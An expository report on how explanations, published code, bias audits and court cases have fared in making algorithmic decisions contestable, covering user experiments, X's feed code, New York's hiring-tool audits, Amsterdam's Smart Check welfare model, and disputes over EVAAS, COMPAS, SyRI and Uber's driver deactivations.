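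The researchers showed eight of the model's predictions to each of 83 lay people. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a few words about who had built the model. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and details of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but the researchers left out anything that would have revealed the model's rule, such as the importance of each feature.

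People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that received more information. Nobody fully worked out the rule.

Correll and colleagues designed these explanations to mislead, so the result shows how a company could use accurate facts to hide discrimination, but not what an honest explanation would do.

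Explanations about fairness may make people's decisions less biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment in which people who received AI assistance with such explanations were less biased, on most measures, than people who decided without AI, and performed slightly better. The researchers could not say why, because they had balanced the explanations so that following them would not in itself improve anyone's decisions. The result is a weak basis for a legal requirement until someone repeats it and finds the reason.

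### Doctors and lawyers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from lay people, as it does in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Professionals know their field and may have more to lose from a mistake. They may also have hundreds of cases to handle, and they work with the system for months instead of 20 minutes.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases, sometimes with advice from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and image-based explanations of what the model was relying on did not reliably prevent this. Such explanations should have been most useful here, because a clinician who recognised that the model was relying on something irrelevant could have ignored its advice. Written cases are easier to study than a busy ward, where a clinician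 can examine the patient but has less time to look at an explanation.

Lawyers may have to judge whether an explanation meets the law and whether the decision was lawful. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) studied how experts on the GDPR assess explanations of a refused loan. They contacted about thirty experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's legal consultant. They saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, a set of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules stating why the model had refused the loan and what would have led it to approve.

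Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand. One interviewee had trouble despite having "read a paper or two" on the subject. A questionnaire respondent suspected that the chart of the whole model was misleading, because it seemed to imply that an applicant could improve her chances by moving money from savings to a current account. The suspicion was sound, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP attributions do not reliably show how changing an input would affect a model's output.

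The experts liked the counterfactuals somewhat better. A small majority of the six who saw them thought they would help a customer contest the decision. But the experts generally considered neither counterfactuals nor SHAP charts adequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. One said the counterfactuals seemed "great to make a customer happy" but did not help assess the risk of discrimination. In the interviews, some asked for a justification of the decision as well as an account of how the model worked, which is close to what Górski proposes.

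Each expert assessed one correct refusal and one in which the model had wrongly classified the customer as high-risk. Their answers hardly differed between the two cases. The researchers asked for opinions of the explanations without asking the experts to look for errors, so this doesn't show that they couldn't have found the mistake. But if specialists struggle to understand an explanation, an ordinary customer is unlikely to make much use of it without help.

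### People who have been refused

Unlike overseers, affected people cannot override the system, and they usually see one decision rather than a long series that might show a pattern. But they know their own circumstances and can immediately recognise a wrong income or a debt that is not theirs. Experiments on car prices or logic questions are therefore weak evidence of how well affected people would use an explanation.

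Most experiments on people affected by a decision measure how they feel about it. In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) asked 138 people to imagine that five banks had refused them a home loan by letter. One bank gave no reason, two gave a reason such as insufficient income, and two said the applicant would have a better chance with a 10% higher income or a 10% smaller loan.

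Any explanation made people rate the decision as fairer and the bank as more attractive, and advice on what to change had a larger effect than a reason alone. Participants found advice to ask for a smaller loan easier to act on than advice to earn more, but they rated the decision no fairer and the bank less attractive. They could not tell from the letters whether the reasons were true, so false reasons would presumably have raised their ratings just as much. Wasserman-Rozen and colleagues had this danger in mind when they argued that AI explanations mainly persuade.

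*Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* describes a similar loan experiment with 267 people. Explanations made them feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either perception. Other research on perceived fairness has given less consistent results, and Langer and Valera cite studies in which explanations had no effect or a negative one.

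All these participants reacted to imaginary decisions. An earlier study, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), acknowledges that its participants had nothing at stake and could not request a human review or appeal. Someone who has actually lost a house may read a letter explaining the decision much more suspiciously.

### Trying to contest a decision

People expect explanations to help them appeal. In interviews for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), members of the public said that an explanation could expose an error, such as incorrect data behind a poor credit score. One American said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

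Research on people who have faced real decisions suggests that they need much more than an explanation. For *Contestability on the Margins*, researchers asked applicants for public services in the United States and India about the whole process, from applying to appealing. The applicants needed to know why an agency had refused them, but knowing this was not enough for them to contest the refusal. Some lacked access to legal knowledge, and some were afraid to challenge the authorities. For example, an immigrant who fears attention from officials may not appeal even if the explanation is clear.

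Social media users have had trouble at a later stage, when they appeal a decision. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a 2018 study by Sarah Myers West of people who had posts removed by platforms. Most of the platforms offered an appeal, but users complained that the instructions were unclear, that nobody replied or resolved the matter, and that they could not reach a human being. A better explanation of why a post was removed would not have solved any of these problems.

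*Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes five points at which a challenge to a decision can fail. The person may not know the reason for the decision, may lack the evidence to dispute it, or may have nowhere to take that evidence. Reviewers may have no clear standard for judging the appeal. Even if the person wins, the decision may not be corrected. The paper argues that research and regulation focus heavily on the first of these failures.

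The experiments on perceived fairness have the same bias, because they stop once the participant has read the letter. In a more useful experiment, researchers would plant a mistake in some applicants' records, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. They would give some applicants the main reasons for the refusal, others a counterfactual, and others a copy of their record, then count how many found the mistake, how many appealed, and how many got the decision reversed. They should include applicants whose refusal was correct, since an explanation that prompted everyone to appeal would be little help to the people reviewing the cases.

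## Field studies of published algorithms and audits

Researchers decide what people see in an experiment, but outside the laboratory a company or public authority usually decides what to publish. The social network X voluntarily published the code behind its feed, New York City required employers to publish audits of their hiring tools, and Amsterdam let journalists examine a model for screening welfare applications. Researchers have since examined how much outsiders could learn in each case.

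### What X released

X, formerly Twitter, first published much of the code for its "For You" feed in March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". According to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), an early reader named Messing found useful numbers in the accompanying files. One reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster then engaged with it. But Messing warned that these numbers were not enough to explain the feed without the model's features, parameters and data, which X had left out.

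In September 2025 X added about 65,000 lines of code, including links to its language model, Grok. In January 2026 it published a rewritten system separately. This time it withheld the ranking values "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It also withheld the trained model and training data, so outsiders could not run the system to see what it would recommend.

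X published its working ranking values and filtering code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Copying a link to a post, for example, counted 40 times as much as a like. X also announced a tool to show users whether it had limited the reach of their posts, according to PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. The published code includes a small pre-trained version of the ranking model, according to *X's Feed Ranking Algorithm*, but X has withheld the full production model and its training data.

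Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July Musk promised to invite independent reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check could help more than another large release of code.

### Tracing the feed backwards

Few researchers have audited a platform by reading its code. A review of 176 studies of algorithms found only one that examined source code directly. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of X's September 2025 code. The audit does not cover X's rewritten system.

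The code ran to about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full. Bekavac and Mayer first listed the components that X had described as live or recently changed. They then started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to whatever had produced it, setting aside any code that the live system could not reach. When a trace reached a model, list or setting that X had not published, they recorded a dead end. They used Claude to help search the code and checked its findings themselves.

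They also graded each component by how much an auditor could learn about it:

| What X published | Example | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its values | Posts more than 48 hours old are dropped before ranking | What the rule does |
| The rule, but not the live values | Posts from accounts the user does not follow score lower | That the reduction exists, but not its size |
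| Only a request to an outside service | Grok labels posts as spam or low quality | That Grok judges posts, but not how |
| Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts | Almost nothing |

They found 13 dead ends, and the parts of X's system that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The system calculates a post's score with 30 weights, all of which X had published as zero. Those values would give every post the same score, and the live values were elsewhere.

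The release also included old code that the live system no longer used. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in this code. One setting had let posts by verified authors bypass a filter in 2023. An auditor who did not check whether the code still ran could have reported this as a current privilege.

### When a model replaces written rules

The ranking of X's feed has become much harder to understand from its code, as the treatment of verified accounts shows. Anyone can buy X's blue checkmark through a subscription. The 2023 code multiplied the score of a post from a blue-check account by 4 for people who followed the account and by 2 for people who did not, so a reader could see that paying increased a post's reach. By 2025 the live code no longer contained those boosts, and X passed the author's verification status to the ranking model as one input among many. The model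 might use it to raise or lower the score, or might ignore it.

With a working model, rather than more code, researchers could test whether verification status affects a post's score by comparing scores for the same posts with the status switched on and off. Bekavac and Mayer recommend requesting this evidence.

X says in the documentation for its May 2026 release, xAI's *x algorithm*, that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A Grok-based model now predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it or respond in other ways. The published code multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.

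A user who studies each release, Mick, gives some recent weights in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. In December 2026 a predicted like was worth 0.708 and a predicted "not interested" −55.72. If the model made only these two predictions, a post's score would be

score = 0.708 × P(like) − 55.72 × P(not interested)

Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 0.05% chance of "not interested". Its score is 0.0708 − 0.0279 = 0.043. Post B has a 15% chance of a like but a 0.2% chance of "not interested", so it scores 0.1062 − 0.1114 = −0.005. Post A ranks higher, even though the user is less likely to like it. Someone who knew both weights but didn't have the model could not have predicted this ranking, because it depends on the difference between a 0.05% and a 0.2% chance of "not interested".

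The weights also change. The penalty for "not interested" was 43.2 in August and had grown by 29% by December. X's frequent releases in late 2026 at least let outsiders follow such changes, whereas the older code received only two substantial updates in two and a half years. But Mick found that the public code lacked one of the switches controlling a new penalty, so he could not confirm that the penalty was active.

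Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that X no longer needs to write a political preference into its code. A model that learns to predict engagement may favour angry posts simply because people react to them. This is plausible, but readers can't tell from the code whether it is true. The 2023 system also relied on a learned model, but it had more written rules for a reader to find.

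The 2025 code contains no definition of "spam" or "low quality", because Grok assigns those labels. Grok might label the same post differently if an auditor ran it again. So even if X published Grok's parameters and instructions, an auditor would also need the label X stored at the time to reconstruct a past decision.

### What researchers can obtain under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to describe the main factors in their recommendations in plain language and to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Regulators can demand an explanation of the recommendation system's design and logic. Vetted researchers can obtain non-public data needed to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children. The act neither lists source code among the things these researchers can request nor excludes it.

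Anyone can read the code X publishes, but X chooses what to include. Under the DSA, far fewer people get access, but they can ask for the evidence they need to answer their question, such as the ranking model's scores for matched posts or logs showing which rules were active.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. The breaches concerned researchers' access to data, X's advertising archive and the misleading design of its checkmark. X broke the rules on data access even though it had published more of its code than any other major platform.

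Studying what users see has often been more informative than reading the code. Twitter's own researchers studied seven countries and found that the algorithm amplified mainstream right-wing politics more than left-wing politics in six of them. In a separate randomised experiment, ranking by engagement amplified emotional posts hostile to other groups. Bekavac and Mayer see code as a way to find out which part of the system causes such effects once other researchers have shown that they exist.

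### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify the people it assesses. The auditor must report how the tool's results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity, but does not have to explain how the tool works. This audit is close to the outcome testing that Taylor recommends.

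The main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues give an example in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

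If a tool gives applicants a score, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. This can hide a disparity in who gets interviews. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. The employer interviews only the top 20, 15 men and 5 women. At the interview cutoff, the women's impact ratio is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33.

### Employers that publish nothing

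About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These low counts do not show that nearly all the employers were ignoring the law.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software for the same kind of job, and only one would need an audit because it gave the score more weight than any other factor. Applicants cannot see how much weight the score received, and the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's view of whether the law applies.

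An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or convinced that its tool is exempt, or it might have commissioned an audit and hidden the results. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine for one violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit with a poor impact ratio might help someone bring one. The employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to decide that the law does not cover them, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

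### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The city kept no public collection, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, which could give a regulator a useful lead. But a ratio above 0.8 was often weaker evidence of fair treatment than it seemed, because in 83% of audits, auditors left out applicants who had not given their race or sex. In several audits, these applicants outnumbered all the others.

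Suppose that in the earlier example another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120 = 0.33 and their impact ratio 0.67. If the tool had advanced all 20, the ratio would be 1. The published 0.8 is therefore compatible with anything from a clear warning sign to equal treatment. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

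An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an applicant often cannot tell whether an audit includes any decisions by the company she applied to. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so its audit could not test how the tool scores people.

### The city's own checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. The department had examined published audits from 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same material and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

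Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Their firm conducts such audits. None of the violations has been proven, and the department declined to commit to investigating all of them fully.

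The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because it had done little to look for it. It had taken the 32 companies it reviewed from researchers' lists of published audits, so it reviewed no employer that had published nothing.

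The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including clearer instructions for complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had reported. Even a much more active department would have trouble with silent employers under the present definition. A better rule would make every employer above a certain size declare which hiring tools it uses and explain why it considers any of them exempt. Failing to file a declaration would be a clear violation, and an inspector could check the explanation.

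### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. Investigations can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and more than half found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher proportion of faulty applications. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over Dutch childcare benefits, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

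City staff in Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up each feature's contribution. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. In response to a public records request, the city gave journalists several versions of the model, its code and its documentation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project's history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the details of the tests.

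The first test used real applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Experts reviewed the cases that the model had flagged. The results for people with and without Dutch citizenship show how much depends on the measure:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
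| Wrongly flagged, out of those who should not have been flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, since a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

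The test also showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Staff then changed how much each past case counted in training. For instance, cases that had merited investigation counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and people without children grew.

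### Bias in the other direction

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. The bias returned, mostly in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November.

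The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the past cases used to train it had been labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have solved this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. The change in bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it because the pilot was fairly small.

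Staff could follow how the model calculated every score, but they did not foresee this result, and the city learned how the model performed on new people only by running a trial. The model's errors also depended on who applied and how investigators judged their cases, neither of which was visible in the model. An interpretable model makes decisions easier to check, but its performance on new people does not become predictable as a result.

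### Whether openness worked

The city discovered the reversal through its own monitoring, so most of the credit goes to testing. Openness allowed journalists to confirm the results independently and to find the bias against parents, which the city had not looked for. Publicity also made the results hard to ignore. Groot Wassink told the city council that he would have struggled to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

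People affected by the system had less influence. Disclosure allowed an advisory council that included welfare recipients to object, and the council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. The council also asked the city to abandon the project but had no power to stop it, and the city went ahead. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

The journalists' access was also incomplete because data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records. Instead, the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation but had to trust the city's figures. The city also could not reproduce some of its earlier results, including how it had divided the data for training and testing.

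The public record is still misleading. The Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it presents the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases, and it omits the pilot's results. A resident who relied on this entry would think the system worked well and would not know why the city abandoned it.

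Openness revealed the model's faults, but the city may have drawn too narrow a conclusion from them. It went back to caseworkers, although it had found in its own analysis that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve the model. It is hard to say whether that would have worked, but a fair decision would have required scrutinizing the caseworkers as closely as the model.

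### Broken rules and missing rules

An authority could pursue some of the problems in these cases as possible breaches of existing law, but others would have remained even if everyone had complied with it.

| Problem | Breach of a disclosure or audit rule? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| X restricted researchers' access to data | Yes, according to the European Commission | Enforce the DSA |
| X's code omitted the trained ranking model | Not in itself, since the release was voluntary | Let vetted researchers run the model |
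| A New York employer's auditor was not independent | Yes, if proved | Inspect the audit and penalise the employer |
| An employer published no audit | Only if the law covered its tool | Require a declaration of tools and exemptions |
| An audit used the median score instead of the real cut-off | No | Test the cut-off that the employer uses |
| Smart Check's bias changed in the pilot | No | Monitor live decisions and stop the system if necessary |

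Better records would help with both kinds of problem. Gerchick and colleagues want a permanent public collection of audits, with a version number for each tool. Bekavac and Mayer want X to mark which published code is in use and to update that code whenever the running system changes. Amsterdam would have needed to keep the exact data used in each test. These measures cost little compared with building the systems.

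## Court disputes over unexplained decisions

Amsterdam disclosed Smart Check after a public records request, but other organisations have refused to explain their systems even when people took them to court. Of four well-known disputes, two in the United States and two in the Netherlands, most did more to limit or end a system's use than to reveal how it worked.

### What people argue about in European cases

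The EU's rule on automated decisions is much older than the current debate about AI. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) traces it to a French law of the late 1970s, through a 1995 EU directive. It found that authorities hardly enforced the rule until the GDPR began to apply in 2018, when the number of cases started to rise.

*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines cases brought before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. It discusses three groups of questions. Questions of scope concern which decisions a company has to explain, for instance whether it must explain one when an employee has glanced at the output. Questions of content concern how much the explanation must include, and questions of balancing concern how to weigh the person's right against trade secrets and other people's interests. The CJEU answered parts of these questions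 in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*, but whether a given explanation is sufficient still depends on the case. Metikoš and Ausloos expect the same uncertainties to return under Article 86 of the AI Act.

Court cases are a small and unusual sample of disputes. Before someone can sue, she has to suspect that an algorithm affected her, and she usually needs backing. A union supported the teachers in Houston, civil society groups brought the case against the Dutch government, and a non-profit organisation supported the drivers. Eric Loomis was already in court as a criminal defendant. The outcomes are therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary applicant would achieve alone.

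### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores with a product called EVAAS. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and a federal court's opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) describes the method in outline. SAS compared the growth in the test results of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the resulting score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

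teacher gain index = value-added score / standard error

A teacher with a score of −4.02 and a standard error of 2 would have an index of −2.01 and get the lowest of five ratings. A teacher with a score of −3.98 and the same standard error would have an index of −1.99 and get the next rating up. One of the teachers' experts said there was no meaningful difference between the two.

In 2012 the district made poor value-added results a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The district fell well short of that goal, but 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of the three school years to 2014.

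SAS kept its code and detailed method secret even from the district, which did not check the scores it received. Teachers got a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. Their expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also refused to recalculate individual scores, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which could change everyone else's results. The judge, Stephen Smith, reasoned that if one wrong score could alter all the others, a teacher would need the data behind every score to verify her own.

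Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The controllers could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and the appeal court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. By the same reasoning, teachers had to be able to test their scores. A right to test a score is different from a right to hear the reasons for it, and in some ways more demanding.

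It is also limited because it protects a teacher only from errors in the calculation. Smith rejected the separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use rationally, since the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". A teacher could therefore confirm that SAS had applied its formula correctly and still lose her job because the formula was a poor measure of teaching.

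The Texas court did not order SAS to reveal anything. Smith wrote that if a public body makes important employment decisions with secret algorithms that prevent a fair hearing, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". His ruling in May 2017 allowed the claim about unfair procedure to go to trial, but the district settled in October. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

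The teachers won this protection without seeing the formula. They had not asked for damages, so the settlement did little for anyone who had already left. The same argument would not help staff at a private school, because the constitutional right to due process restricts only public bodies. The case still mattered beyond Houston, because teachers' unions had filed more than a dozen lawsuits over test-based evaluations at about the same time, according to Education Week (2017).

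### Loomis and the sentencing score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool that Rudin compared with her three-rule model. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, which covered misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

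Northpointe, which made COMPAS, did not disclose how it weighted the factors. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his history, including one that recorded 12 previous arrests. He appealed, arguing that he could not check the accuracy of a score without knowing how Northpointe had calculated it.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he could verify the answers in his COMPAS report and use other information to argue that its scores were wrong. All seven justices agreed with the result, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

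This was a weak check because, if the report had listed 12 arrests instead of two, Loomis could have corrected the number but would not have known how much his score should fall. Northpointe could have rerun COMPAS with the correct number and told him the new score without revealing its weights. Secrecy also left the two sides arguing about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each offender with others of the same gender. Without deciding who was right, the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the use of gender because it accepted that gender made the predictions more accurate.

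The court did restrict how judges could use COMPAS. They may not use its scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry written warnings, including that:

- the weights are secret
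- the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge good reasons to distrust COMPAS in general, but they don't show which defendants' scores are wrong. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argues that the court failed to protect due process.

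The court's best defence is that the scores may not have mattered. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS. But the judge said this only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people are not very reliable at identifying what influenced them.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records, so his sentence stood. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, told customers in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that Wisconsin could continue to use the software.

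### SyRI and the secret risk model

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Officials devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The groups that sued challenged the legislation behind SyRI rather than a decision about one person.

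The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the judges. It said people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also described SyRI as a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. The law also did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so someone could be under suspicion without knowing there was anything to challenge.

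In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life. The judges accepted that the state had good reason to fight fraud, but found the legislation too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion on private life. They also worried about discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts" and the secrecy prevented anyone from checking whether the model was biased. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* describes the outcome as an order to stop using SyRI. The government did not appeal.

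Under Article 8, the Dutch government had to justify its intrusion into people's private lives, and it could not do so while hiding the evidence. In Wisconsin, Loomis had to show that the use of a secret score had made his sentencing unfair, so secrecy hurt his case rather than the state's.

The government's worry about evasion was reasonable. If officials treated very low water use as a sign that nobody lived at an address, a fraudster who knew this could leave a tap running. That is a reason to hide the indicators from the public, but not from a court. A judge or independent expert could have examined the model in confidence, much as the CJEU later proposed for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

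### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

The drivers' cases are the only ones of the four in which a court ordered explanations of individual decisions. Uber had accused drivers of fraud and shut them out of the app they used to earn money. In some cases Uber said it had detected irregular trips, and in others it said drivers had used software to manipulate the app. The drivers received no further explanation and could not appeal, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

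In April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers in one such case. This was the most direct remedy in the four disputes, but Uber had not appeared in court, so the judgment is weak evidence of what happens when a company defends itself.

Uber contested three linked cases against it and Ola, another ride-hailing company, which reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. One concerned four drivers Uber had deactivated, three from the UK and one from Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of that ruling, there had been no personal contact. WageIndicator also describes the other two cases. In one, drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their average ratings. In the other, drivers asked Ola about the "fraud probability score" and "earning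 profile" it had given them, and about how it allocated journeys.

The main dispute was over which decisions counted as automated. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the deactivations, so they were not fully automated and it did not owe the drivers an explanation. A lower court had accepted this, but in April 2023 the appeal judges found that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers. They also treated several routine functions as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating prices.

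The judges also rejected the companies' reliance on trade secrets. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the ruling means that companies cannot use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining a decision. Metikoš fears that the procedure the CJEU later set out for trade secret claims gives companies an easy way to delay, because the authorities are already overwhelmed.

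Uber delayed even without that procedure. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. It accepted Uber's explanation to a third driver, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*. Uber could evidently produce an acceptable explanation, which makes it harder to blame the delay on technical difficulty.

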